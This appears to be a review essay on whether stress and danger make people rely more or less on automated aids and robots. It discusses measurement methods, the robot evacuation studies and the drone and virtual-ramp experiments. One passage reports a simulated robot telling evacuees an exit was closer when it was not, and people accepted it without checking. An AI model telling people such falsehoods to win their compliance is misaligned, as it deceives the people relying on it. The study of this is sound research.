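# Does threat or stress raise or lower trust in automation?

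## What stress, trust and reliance mean in these studies

An automated aid is a machine or program, including an AI system, that informs or advises a person or acts on their behalf. Researchers disagree about how stress and danger affect people's use of such aids. In some experiments people relied more on the aid, in others they checked it more or took over from it, and in others there was no general effect.

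The direction of the effect matters because organisations often expect a human operator to catch an automated system's mistakes. If danger makes operators more willing to follow the aid, that safeguard is weakest in an emergency. If it makes them less willing, a frightened operator may switch off a system that was right. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* describes both kinds of failure outside the laboratory. Pilots left an autopilot in charge while it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Paper-mill operators, in contrast, rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

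### Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour

Trust, as Lee and See defined it for the field, is the attitude that an aid will help a person reach their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is the act of following the aid's advice, leaving it in charge, or not checking it. Lee and See link the two with a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this. For example, an operator may trust an aid and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on.

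People can also rely on automation they don't trust. Suppose a ship's officer thinks poorly of the collision-avoidance program on the bridge. A fishing boat comes out of the fog, and the program recommends a turn to starboard. Working out a course by hand would take three minutes that the officer doesn't have, so the officer follows the recommendation. A questionnaire would accurately show low trust, even though the ship's log would accurately show reliance. Low stakes can have the same effect, since a participant who doubts the aid but loses nothing by a wrong answer may follow it just to finish.

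Trust ratings and reliance can diverge even in experiments without stress. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave people an aid for identifying colours. Its reliability, the share of cases in which it was right, rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. People's use of the aid followed its reliability, but the two groups' trust ratings did not differ. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies and concluded that a drop in reported trust does not consistently bring a matching drop in reliance. A result about how stress affects trust ratings therefore does not establish how stress affects behaviour.

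Parasuraman and Riley called the two ways reliance can go wrong misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance, or following an aid when one should not. Disuse is ignoring or switching off an aid that would have helped, and they named false alarms as a common cause. More reliance under stress is therefore not good or bad in itself. If an aid is right nine times in ten, more reliance may well mean fewer mistakes.

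### Stress and the conditions that come with it

Stress is the bodily and mental response to demands that a person feels barely able to meet. Doroc, Yadav and Murawski explain in *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity* that the body responds at two speeds. Heart rate and sweating rise within seconds and settle within minutes after the stressor ends. The hormone cortisol takes minutes to rise and stays high for 40 to 60 minutes afterwards. People tested straight after a fright may therefore be in a rather different state from people tested twenty minutes later.

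Threat is the prospect of harm or loss, whether real, simulated or only described. People can face a threat without feeling stress if they don't know about it or are used to it, and they can feel stress without being in physical danger. Risk is a narrower term, meaning the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by its severity. By this formula, a 1% chance of losing €1,000 and a 0.1% chance of losing €10,000 carry the same risk, an expected loss of €10, though people may react to them differently. Experimenters who "raise the risk" may be changing the probability or the severity.

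Workload is how much attention and effort a person's tasks take, and time pressure is a shortage of time to do them. Both can occur without danger. For example, a clerk who has to enter forty invoices before five o'clock has a high workload and a deadline but faces little risk. Danger can also occur with a low workload, as when a technician beside an unstable pressure tank has only one gauge to watch.

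Studies often combine these conditions. Time pressure is the most problematic because it affects reliance directly, since someone with no time to check an aid has to accept its answer or ignore it. In *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, McGuire and Bernkopf (2023) raise this point about an earlier experiment by Rice and Keller. People in that experiment relied more on an aid under time pressure, but they may have done so because they were short of time rather than because of any stress this produced.

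An experiment by Doroc and colleagues suggests that the effects of stress and time pressure can be separated, though it involved no automated aid. Forty-two people, mostly students, had up to 40 seconds per problem to judge whether some selection from a set of items could reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit. In an unplanned analysis of the participants whose cortisol had clearly risen, a one-standard-deviation increase in the cortisol response went with a 4.5-point drop in accuracy on problems where time ran out. On the other problems the drop was 0.7 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. But people with a higher cortisol response also ran out of time slightly more often. Stress can apparently add to the time pressure that lowers accuracy, which makes the two effects harder to separate.

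### Integral and incidental stress

The source of the stress also matters. Research on emotion distinguishes integral feelings, which arise from the decision at hand, from incidental ones, which carry over from something unrelated. Lerner, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Emotion and Decision Making*, illustrate integral feelings with a person who drives because they are afraid of flying, although driving the same distance is more dangerous. For incidental feelings, they cite an experiment by Johnson and Tversky, whose participants read upsetting newspaper stories and then estimated how many people die of various causes. The stories raised their estimates for all causes, even ones unrelated to the stories.

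The same distinction applies to stress. A pilot whose engine has failed and who consults a diagnostic program about it is under integral stress, and has more reason than usual to care whether the program is right. A radiologist who reads scans with an AI system's help just after a furious argument with a colleague is under incidental stress. The argument gives the radiologist no extra reason to care whether the AI is right, so any change in how closely the radiologist checks it is spillover.

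Incidental feelings usually spill over without the person noticing, according to Lerner and colleagues, and the kind of feeling matters as well as its unpleasantness. Fearful people are pessimistic about future events, while angry people are optimistic. A stressor that angers people by humiliating them might therefore push their judgement of an aid the opposite way from one that scares them, even if both raise the heart rate equally. The review *The Arithmetic of Emotion* found few attempts to compare the two sources of feeling, so applying a result from incidental stress to a real emergency requires a fairly large assumption.

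### How researchers measure trust and reliance

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) groups measures of trust in automation into three types: self-report, behavioural and physiological. The usual self-report tool is the Jian scale, a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Respondents rate twelve statements from 1 to 7. Some express trust ("I am confident in the system") and others suspicion ("The system is deceptive"). Researchers typically reverse the scores on the suspicion items and average all twelve.

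The scale is less well founded than its popularity suggests. Experts reviewing it for the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) noted that the scale's developers tested single words but then issued a questionnaire of whole sentences, without reporting how they turned the words into sentences. The developers also treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension, whereas later statistical analyses found two related but distinct factors. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, add that researchers often have to use trust questionnaires borrowed from other fields and not validated for AI.

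A lower trust score after a stressor could partly reflect the respondent's mood. If a bad mood makes people more pessimistic about unrelated dangers, it may also lower their ratings of a computer program.

Some researchers therefore measure trust by how much money people will risk. In the trust game, which McGuire and Bernkopf adapted, a participant decides how much money to give a partner, here an AI, knowing that the sum will be multiplied and that the partner may or may not share the proceeds. The amounts people invested correlated moderately with their trust ratings (about 0.5 for each of two AI partners, where 1 is a perfect match) but hardly at all with their reliance, measured by how often they had followed the AI's advice (0.10).

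The most informative common measure of reliance on advice is the switch rate, the share of initial disagreements in which a person switches to the aid's answer. To measure it, a study has the person answer alone, see the aid's answer, and then give a final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, trace this sequence to the "judge-advisor" set-up.

Suppose a person works through 100 cases and at first disagrees with the aid in 40. If the person switches to the aid's answer in 24 of those 40, the switch rate is 24/40, or 60%.

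Final agreement with the aid doesn't show how often a person switches to its answer. If the first person keeps the 60 answers that matched the aid's from the start, their final answers match in 60 + 24 = 84 cases out of 100. On the same assumption, a second person who disagrees at first in only 20 cases, and switches in 4 of them, also ends with 84% agreement, but mostly by reaching the same answers independently. Their switch rate is 20%, a third of the first person's.

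The error can make stress appear to change reliance when it hasn't. Suppose stress worsens the first person's own judgement, so that initial disagreements rise from 40 to 60, but the willingness to yield stays at 60%. The person now changes 36 answers, and final agreement is 40 + 36 = 76%. A researcher who looked only at agreement would report that stress had reduced reliance by eight points.

The switch rate also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Suppose the aid was right in 28 of the original 40 disagreements and wrong in 12. If all 24 changes were to correct answers, the person missed only four pieces of good advice. If 12 were to correct answers and 12 to incorrect ones, the person accepted all of the aid's errors and rejected 16 pieces of good advice. The switch rate is 60% in both cases. Researchers can tell them apart only if the tasks have right answers, and in some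 experiments they don't. Yang, Zhu and Rau (2026), in *Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction*, asked people to plan a schedule and stock supplies for a quarantine, where no choice was objectively correct. Each task also had only five problems, so one switch changed a participant's rate on that task by at least 20 percentage points.

Verification means looking at the raw information to see whether the aid is right. Experimenters usually measure how much of the necessary information a person opens before acting. If checking the aid requires two instrument readings and the person opens one, the score is 50%. Experimenters may also time the decision, though fear can slow a decision as easily as care can. More verification counts as less reliance, but it doesn't necessarily lower the switch rate. Someone who checks a good aid thoroughly will keep finding that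 it is right, and so may follow it more often. An experimenter who counts checks and one who counts changed answers could therefore report opposite effects of stress from the same behaviour.

One measure of reliance on aids that act on their own, such as autopilots, is whether and how soon the person takes over manual control. Lee and See caution that treating reliance as either on or off is a simplification, since people also use an aid in some modes and not in others.

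### How laboratories produce stress and risk

Experimenters cannot ethically put volunteers in real danger to see whether they trust a computer, so every method uses a substitute for danger. The best-established substitute is the Trier Social Stress Test. In the version that Doroc and colleagues ran, each participant spent five minutes preparing a speech, five minutes persuading a panel to hire them for their dream job, and five minutes counting down from 2,047 in steps of 17. Two confederates posing as experts watched. In the placebo version, participants talked about their hobbies and counted up from zero in steps of 15, with no one watching.

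The test combines social judgement with a lack of control, which raises cortisol more than other laboratory methods do. Researchers can confirm the effect with saliva samples and anxiety questionnaires. Only 27 of the 41 people whom Doroc and colleagues kept in the analysis, however, met their criteria for a cortisol response. The test reproduces the bodily state of stress quite well, and that state continues after the test ends, but it cannot reproduce danger. In experiments on reliance, the stress is also incidental to using the aid, because the panel has left by the time the aid appears and the aid could not have helped with the speech.

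Time limits are easy to impose and reproduce a real feature of emergencies. But for the reason McGuire and Bernkopf gave, they cannot show the effect of stress alone.

In a cover story, the experimenter tells participants, for example, that a route runs through hostile territory or that a wrong diagnosis will harm a patient. This makes the threat part of the task, and the experimenter can make it as severe as the story allows, but participants know that nothing will happen. Yang and colleagues had participants read about a COVID-19 emergency and imagine themselves in it for three minutes. Negative feelings rose in the medium-stress and high-stress groups, but skin conductance, a measure of sweating, rose reliably only in the high-stress group. The researchers called the method inadequate. Fike and colleagues found the same limitation in several studies they reviewed, where the high risk existed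 only in how the task was described.

Paying for performance gives mistakes a small cost, but how stressful that is depends largely on whether participants can lose money. McGuire and Bernkopf paid $0.40 for each correct answer and deliberately used gains rather than losses, which might have added stress. Payments of this kind change how hard people try, but they can hardly be called a threat. Other experimenters tell participants that poor performance will prolong the session without extra pay. That is a real loss, but a much less serious one than a crash.

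Virtual reality comes closest to putting participants in bodily danger. A participant in a headset walks across a laboratory floor while seeing a ramp that stands either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground. Before each crossing, an aid advises on how to protect the ramp. After a wrong choice the ramp cracks, and a participant who does not retreat in time falls for a second and a half before the scene fades to white. The height changes only the severity of a mistake, and because the aid's advice bears on the fall, the threat is integral. People rate the high ramp as riskier, and virtual heights can provoke physical reactions similar to those at real heights. But the feeling of danger fades with repetition, participants can end it by taking off the headset, and experimenters screen out people with a clinical fear of heights. The method also leaves out an operator's responsibility for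 other people's lives, since only the participant falls.

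## The case that threatened people lean harder on automation

Following an automated aid's advice usually takes less effort than judging it. To decide whether the aid is right, a person has to recall how well it has done before, look at the evidence, form an opinion and compare it with the aid's answer. If stress leaves people less able to think deliberately, they will do less of this and settle for an answer that is already available, such as the aid's. A frightened person should therefore follow the aid more often than a calm one.

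Suppose a gas alarm goes off at a chemical plant and a diagnostic program identifies valve 12 as the source of the leak. With the alarm ringing, the operator shuts the valve without first comparing the pressure on either side of it. On a quiet day the operator would make that comparison, and might remember that the program identified the wrong valve last month.

If the argument is right, threatened people should follow automated aids more often. Their decisions should also depend less on how good the aid has been, because they no longer make the effort to remember its record. To show either effect, researchers need a comparison group that does the same task with the same aid but without the threat. Finding that 90% of frightened people obey a machine proves little if 90% of calm people would obey it too. Few of the best-known experiments include such a group.

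### What the stress research supports

There is some evidence that stress makes people worse at hard thinking. Stressed participants in Doroc and colleagues' experiment were less accurate, but almost all of the loss came on problems where time ran out, which looks more like slower thinking than giving up on thinking. The experiment also included no aid, so it can't show what participants would have done if they had been given a ready answer.

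Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, apply the idea to machines. They cite earlier research in which people in emergencies became passive and accepted most instructions, and suggest that stress hormones may be responsible. They also suggest that adrenaline may narrow attention to the most obvious way out, so that people don't realise they have a choice. They offer these as possible explanations for a result that surprised them, and had not yet tested either.

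Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, propose a more social mechanism. Some earlier work suggests that people see human qualities in machines almost by reflex, and that suppressing this takes mental effort. A demanding or frightening situation would leave less effort for that. It would also give people more reason to want a capable teammate, so they might treat a robot as one. This too is a hypothesis left for later experiments to test.

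Research on real evacuations gives some reason to doubt that people who obey a robot during a fire alarm do so because fear has disabled their judgement. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) cites a finding by Kuligowski, who studies how people behave in fires, that panic is rare in emergencies. People tend to form crowds and follow them in a calm and orderly way, and they may follow robots calmly too.

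Another gap in the argument is that weakened deliberation should push people towards whatever is easiest, which isn't always the aid's advice. A driver with twenty years of habits may find it easiest to brake hard in a skid, whatever the dashboard recommends. The argument works best for aids that are conspicuous and simple to follow, like a robot pointing down a corridor. More reliance also wouldn't necessarily show that people are thinking less, because someone who knows that they think badly when frightened has a good reason to lean on a reliable aid. The two explanations predict different behaviour when the aid is bad, because a person who is still thinking should then rely on it less.

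### Choosing a route for a convoy

Lyons and Stokes (2011), in *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, came closest to a direct comparison of high and low risk. Their 40 participants played Convoy Leader, a computer task of picking a route for a military convoy. A human adviser recommended one route, while an automated map gave information favoring another. Each participant faced a low-risk, a moderate-risk and a high-risk scenario, which differed in how exposed the routes were to attack.

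At high risk, participants followed the human adviser less. Lyons and Stokes took this to suggest that participants were relying more on the automation. However, participants reported no difference in their intentions to rely on the human or on the automation.

The low-risk scenario gives this experiment a comparison that most others lack, although nobody was in danger and a lower-risk scenario does not necessarily make participants calm. The greater problem is what participants were comparing. Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn later used the same task and described its materials in *In Automation We Trust?* (2016). A map showed where roadside bombs had gone off and where insurgents were active. It recommended a route only implicitly, by showing that one had the fewest bomb sites and the least enemy territory beside it. In a 30-second video, an intelligence officer recommended a different route based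 on separate information that participants could not inspect.

If the original version worked the same way, participants could see the history of attacks, and the human adviser's recommendation contradicted it. Relying on the visible evidence when more is at stake would be sensible even if the map were printed on paper. Lyons and Stokes also raised the risk by making the routes more open to attack, so the more dangerous maps may have contained stronger evidence against the adviser's route.

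It is unclear whether the choice counts as reliance on an aid. Studying a record of past attacks is closer to verification, so the same behaviour could support the rival view that danger makes people check. Pearson and colleagues' version also included a third route that neither source recommended, so its players could reject the officer without accepting the map.

Pearson and colleagues questioned whether the human adviser's recommendations were consistent across scenarios, since inconsistency could have changed how much participants trusted him over time. They also thought a sample of 40 people was too small.

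In their follow-up, 126 undergraduates did the convoy task once, online, for course credit. Before the task, they filled in a questionnaire about how readily they trust other people in general. Afterwards they rated their workload and their trust in the officer and in the map. They also answered one question, on a five-point scale, about how risky the situation had seemed.

Perceived risk predicted trust in the officer but not in the map. After controlling for workload and general trustingness, a student who saw the risk as one standard deviation higher than average trusted the officer about 0.23 standard deviations more. General trustingness was a stronger predictor, at 0.50. If threat acts by weakening deliberation, there is no reason to expect this preference for the human, unless a man talking on video was easier to turn to than the map.

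The result is weak evidence about cause, however, because Pearson and colleagues measured how risky students found the situation but did not vary the risk. Every student saw the same city and routes, with only the order of the two sources varying, so there was no low-risk group for comparison. Students rated the risk after they had heard the officer and made their choice, so those who found him convincing may have come to see the city as more dangerous because of what he said. Alternatively, more absorbed students may have taken both the danger and the officer more seriously. Students filling in a web survey can also rate a convoy's risk as high without feeling threatened.

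Pearson and colleagues present their findings as contradicting those of Lyons and Stokes, but the two studies conflict less than they seem to, at least for the automation. Lyons and Stokes found a change in behaviour but not in stated intentions, while Pearson and colleagues analysed trust ratings and not route choices. Neither team found people saying they would lean more on the automation when the risk was higher.

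### Following a robot out of a smoky building

The most striking evidence for this position comes from *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). A robot guided each participant to a meeting room, and the researchers then staged a fire to see whether the participant would follow the same robot when the alarm went off. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes before.

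Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure in more detail. The study had 42 volunteers, including those in some smaller exploratory trials. Most were college students, and none knew the study's real purpose. The robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it. On its bad runs, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. For several people it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

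Each volunteer then read a magazine article and filled in a survey in the meeting room with the door closed. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the smoke alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which was now lit with red LEDs and pointing with its arms towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the way they had come in, which was in a different direction.

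Across all the trials, Wagner and colleagues report that 27 of 29 people (93%) followed or stood by a robot that had failed earlier, as did all 13 people whose robot had not failed. Robinette gave R&D World a tally that differs by one person, with 37 people following the robot, two waiting beside it and three leaving by the marked exit. In one of the exploratory trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, but most people still did not leave the way they had entered.

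This fits the second prediction, that people under threat stop using what they know about an aid. Most participants said they had noticed the robot's earlier mistake but followed it anyway. Many did not notice the exit sign and looked almost entirely at the robot, as people with narrowed attention would. Afterwards, 81% agreed that following the robot meant they had trusted it. Wagner and colleagues suspect that these people inferred their trust from having followed it.

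But the experiment had no comparison group that left the building with the robot when there was no smoke or alarm, so we can't tell how much of the 93% was due to the emergency. The same people had also followed the robot around a wrong room when there was no emergency, though the experimenters had instructed them to.

Other experiments that Wagner and colleagues review suggest that calm people also readily obey robots. In one by Salem and colleagues, participants carried out a robot's odd request even after it had made errors. In another, a robot asked people to let it into a locked dormitory. Groups let it in about 70% of the time, and individuals did so about 80% of the time when it was disguised as a food-delivery robot. Of the fifteen people who recognised that it might be carrying a bomb, thirteen let it in anyway. None of these people was escaping from anything. If calm people comply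 at such rates, threat can't raise compliance much further.

The evacuees also may not have felt very threatened. Some treated the smoke as part of the experiment, and others said they saw and smelled it but did not think they were in immediate danger. According to Wagner and colleagues, participants followed the robot whether or not they found the emergency realistic. If fear were the reason they followed, the sceptics would probably have followed less often, though so few people refused that such a difference would be hard to detect.

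Participants may also have followed the robot for more ordinary reasons. Smoke filled the hallway they had entered through, so going another way made some sense. The robot was labeled as being for emergencies, and a participant might reasonably have thought that getting lost on the way to a meeting room had little bearing on how it would perform in one. The researchers surmised that the robot had become an "authority figure" under the time pressure of the emergency.

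Later experiments in real buildings could supply part of the missing comparison. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023) describes a procedure in which a robot leads each person to a desk before the emergency and towards an unfamiliar, more distant exit after it begins. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a similar surprise alarm, with nearly seventy participants so far, and measures each person's speed, distance from the robot and delay in responding. Researchers could use such measures to compare how closely the same person follows a robot before and after an alarm. The test would still be imperfect because the experimenter tells people to follow the robot on the first trip but lets them decide on the second.

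### The same emergency on a computer screen

In simulated evacuations, by contrast, people were much less likely to follow a robot that had earlier guided them badly. For *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) built a virtual office and recruited people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They analysed 319 participants after exclusions. A robot led each participant to a meeting room, either directly or by a roundabout route. The program then announced a fire and gave the participant 30 seconds to get out. Among participants the robot had led directly, 71% followed it to an exit, compared with 24% of those it had led by a roundabout route.

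Robinette and colleagues also tried to restore participants' trust after the robot made a mistake. An apology or promise made straight after the mistake had no significant effect. The same words during the emergency brought the rate of following back to about the level of the robot that had guided well. The message "This exit is closer" had the same effect, although it wasn't really true, since a marked exit was about equally near. Participants accepted the message without checking. The argument from weakened deliberation predicts this behaviour, but participants had only 30 seconds and could hardly have measured the distances. Every version of the simulation was an emergency, so it had no calm group either.

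*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes experiments in which people had to find their way out of a virtual maze twice, choosing each time whether to use a robot guide. In one experiment, 106 people tried to earn a $1 bonus that began to shrink after 30 seconds. In the other, 129 people were asked to act as if they were in a real emergency and would "survive" only if they got out in time.

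| | Bonus | Simulated emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the robot in round one | 84.9% | 69.8% |
| Chose it again after good guidance | 83% | 97% |
| Chose it again after bad guidance | 70% | about 50% |

Both predictions failed in these experiments. Fewer people used the robot at the start when they imagined their lives were at stake than when they were offered a bonus, and many who declined said they were unwilling to let a machine decide whether they survived. The robot's record also had a larger effect on whether people used it in the emergency than in the bonus experiment. Reported trust fell by 53% after bad guidance in both experiments, but people offered the bonus often kept using a robot they no longer trusted, some out of curiosity and some because they thought poor help was better than none.

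The comparison is loose because Robinette and colleagues ran the emergency and bonus scenarios as separate experiments and did not randomly assign people to them. The emergency robot had arms and safety signs that the bonus robot lacked, and the instructions and clocks also differed. People chasing a shrinking bonus were under some pressure too. The emergency took place on a web page, probably viewed from home, and some participants compared it to going for a high score in a video game. Robinette and colleagues acknowledge that pretending is unlikely to produce the adrenaline of a real emergency.

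That limitation leaves room for the argument that fear weakens deliberation. Perhaps people at a computer, who felt no fear, could still weigh the robot's mistakes, while people who smelled smoke could not. On screen, 24% followed a robot that had failed, compared with 93% who followed or waited by one in a real hallway. But much besides fear differed between the two. The real robot was standing in front of people, and its presence alone can affect whether they comply. In an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues, which Wagner and colleagues also discuss, participants threw books in the trash when a robot in the room asked them to, but not when it asked over a video link. The simulation also displayed its exit sign clearly, and most of those who rejected the robot went to the exit it marked. To separate fear from these other differences, researchers would have to stage the physical evacuation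 with and without the smoke and alarm.

### Simulated decisions to kill

Holbrook and colleagues tested how much people relied on a robot that had no information. Participants controlled an armed drone in a simulation and had to kill enemies without harming civilians. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction left by a drone strike.

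In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a tick for enemies or a tilde for allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall the symbol and say how confident they were. The robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned participants that it could be wrong. It agreed with them in half the rounds and disagreed in the other half, regardless of the correct answer, and participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right.

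In the first experiment 135 students worked with a humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen. When it disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 58.3% of the time. In the second, 423 people took part online with robots that were more or less humanlike, and the switch rate was 67.3%. The final choice to fire or withdraw went against participants' own first judgement in 61.9% and 66.7% of disagreements. (In UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024) this became about two-thirds of people, but the figures are shares of disagreements.)

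Switching made participants less accurate. There were only two possible answers, so when the robot disagreed, it was right only if the participant's first answer was wrong. The students' first answers were right 72.1% of the time, so the robot was right in only about 28% of disagreements. If the students had ignored it, their accuracy would have stayed the same, but it fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. Online, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than chance.

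Holbrook and colleagues had no comparison group who did the same memory task with nothing at stake, for example by sorting the photographs into warehouses and car parks. Reliance on the useless aid was high, but it might have been just as high without the grave, though imaginary, stakes. The task was hard, participants had no way to discover that the robot was guessing, and in the online experiment they rated it as better at the task than themselves (3.8 against 2.9 on a five-point scale). That belief would give them a reason to switch whether or not they were frightened. Participants who thought the robot more intelligent did switch more often, as did those who were less sure of their own first answer.

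Holbrook and colleagues write that their task was not "particularly stressful", and they do not claim to have shown an effect of stress. They recommend using virtual reality to test whether threatening circumstances make people defer more.

In both of Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, participants were less willing to switch when they had first identified the people on the ground as civilians, so that agreeing with the robot meant treating them as targets. If participants found killing civilians more upsetting than sparing an enemy, they relied on the robot less when more seemed to be at stake. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers had also told participants that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, and some participants may just have been reluctant to fire.

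## The case that danger makes people check and take over

The argument for the opposite view is that people have more reason to check an automated aid's answer when an error would do more harm. Accepting the answer unchecked saves time but carries some chance of error. A pharmacist may glance at a dispensing program's suggested dose of cough syrup and accept it. If the program suggests a dose of a heart drug that can kill at three times the right amount, the pharmacist has good reason to look up the patient's weight and work out the dose by hand, even if the program is equally likely to be right in both cases.

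The pharmacist can also think equally well of the program in both cases. Danger should therefore make people check more, or rely less, without necessarily lowering the trust they report. Someone with nothing to lose may not bother to act on their doubts. Chancey and colleagues found some support for this. Trust ratings helped explain how much participants complied with an aid when poor performance would supposedly prolong the session, but not when it had no such consequence. The review *The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust* argues that people need trust only where they face a risk or believe they do, though it describes the research on automation as limited.

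Checking is useful only if the available information can reveal an error and there is time to read it, while taking over is useful only if the person would do the job better than the aid. Higher stakes do not make anyone more skilled. The argument is mainly about stakes, and it assumes a person calm enough to weigh the consequences of a mistake. Someone too frightened to think might not behave as it predicts.

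### Checking an aid 70 metres up

The best evidence that danger increases checking comes from Hoesterey and Onnasch, who used the virtual ramp set either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground. Their 65 participants played operators repairing transmitters on another planet. Before each crossing, they had to use four instrument readings, such as temperature and cosmic radiation, to work out which of seven possible states the atmosphere was in. Six of the states would damage the ramp, and each of those six required a different protective alloy. Participants also had to pull a trigger whenever they heard their operator number.

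Of the participants, 31 used an information aid and the other 34 used a decision aid. The information aid reported whether anything was wrong and whether the cause was chemical or energetic. That cut the harmful possibilities from six to three, so its users still had to open at least two readings to reach a diagnosis. The decision aid gave the exact state and the liquids to mix for the alloy. Its users could go straight to the ramp or first check the aid, which meant opening two readings if it reported a problem and all four if it reported none.

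Everyone made 16 crossings at each height, in alternating blocks of four, so Hoesterey and Onnasch could compare each person's behaviour under high and low threat. The staged fire at Georgia Tech didn't allow that comparison.

At 70 metres, users of the decision aid opened more of the readings needed to confirm its diagnosis than they did at half a metre. They also took longer over each crossing, 42.6 seconds compared with 38.7. Users of the information aid, who needed the readings anyway, opened the same share at both heights. Height made no difference to how much either group said they trusted their aid, on either the Jian scale or a single question.

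Users of the decision aid also checked less as the session went on, which is understandable because the aid never failed. The decline was much smaller at 70 metres, but even there they checked less than users of the information aid did, so the danger reduced their reliance without removing it.

*The Influence of Risk on Driver Trust in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Petersen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) found a similar result for trust ratings. The study put drivers in a simulated semi-autonomous car and used fog to halve how far they could see. In preliminary results from 27 drivers, the fog barely changed reported trust. Someone with only the ramp experiment's questionnaires would also have concluded that danger had no effect.

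The ramp experiment can't show whether people at a height are better at catching an error, because both aids were right every time. The share of correct diagnoses was no higher at 70 metres than at half a metre. Hoesterey and Onnasch had also told participants that the aid was very reliable but that, for their own safety, they should always verify its diagnosis. Participants may therefore have checked more at 70 metres because this instruction seemed more relevant there.

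Hoesterey and Onnasch also excluded three people who never checked the aid, so the results describe people who were willing to check at least sometimes. The experiment also lost some of the most frightened people, including one volunteer who met the criterion for a clinical fear of heights and another who stopped after first seeing the drop. Those who remained did not rate even the high ramp as extremely risky. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about fear strong enough to interfere with thinking, which is what the argument from weakened deliberation is about.

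Some of the extra time may also have been stalling, since participants could delay stepping out over the drop by reading instruments. Users of the information aid had the same reason to stall, but their crossings took only 1.7 seconds longer at 70 metres, compared with 3.9 seconds for users of the decision aid. The difference between the groups in the readings they opened is stronger evidence, because it was statistically reliable and the difference in extra time was not.

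### Stepping in for an autonomous teammate

Taking over is a stronger step than checking. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) reports an experiment at George Mason University in which thirty participants each received $50. One group would lose $10 if they scored below a preset level in a computer game, and the other would lose $40. The researchers chose $40 because earlier work suggested that people feel loss aversion, a stronger response to losses than to equal gains, only when the sum is about that large.

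In the seven-minute game, enemies moved towards a no-fly zone. Each participant had four drones to guard one side, and an autonomous teammate had four to guard the other. Participants could cross over and destroy enemies on the teammate's side. Those with $40 at stake did this more often, and fewer enemies got through in their games, but they did not score significantly higher. Shaw takes the interventions as a sign of lower trust and suggests that people in high-risk situations may under-rely on automation and give themselves unnecessary work.

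The scoring rules help show when stepping in was worthwhile. A red enemy was worth 50 points if the participant destroyed it on their own side or the teammate destroyed it on the other. It was worth only 30 if the participant destroyed it on the teammate's side, and 30 points were deducted if it reached the no-fly zone. For orange enemies, these amounts were halved. Successfully stepping in against a red enemy therefore scored 20 points less than leaving it to the teammate if the teammate would have destroyed it, and 60 points more if the teammate would have missed it. Even an intervention that was certain to succeed raised the average score only if the teammate's chance of success was below 75%.

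Shaw does not report the teammate's success rate. More enemies got through on its side than on the participants', so some of the interventions were probably justified. If many others only duplicated what the teammate was about to do, that would explain why participants let fewer enemies through without scoring more. But with only 30 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference in scores. Participants also only had to clear a threshold to keep their money. Someone with $40 at stake might sensibly give up a few points on average to avoid a disastrous game in which the teammate missed several enemies in a row.

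The interventions also may not reflect distrust. People with more to lose probably try harder at everything, and a player who manages their own side well has drones to spare for the teammate's. That player would intervene often even if they trusted the teammate. To separate the two explanations, researchers could repeat the game with a teammate that participants know to be flawless. If people with $40 at stake still intervened more often than people with less at stake, effort would be the better explanation.

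Shaw's report charts the differences but gives no test statistics for them, so their strength is hard to judge. Satterfield's dissertation, *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation*, combines a study of trust in an autonomous teammate with one on people's earlier experience of the automation. Satterfield calls the findings "mixed" on whether trust falls as risk rises.

### Handing over a task when people could be hurt

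An earlier experiment by Perkins and colleagues was part of the reason the George Mason researchers had expected trust to fall. Participants in that experiment planned routes with an automated aid, and a cover story described driving hazards along the way. They relied on the aid less when the hazards were greater.

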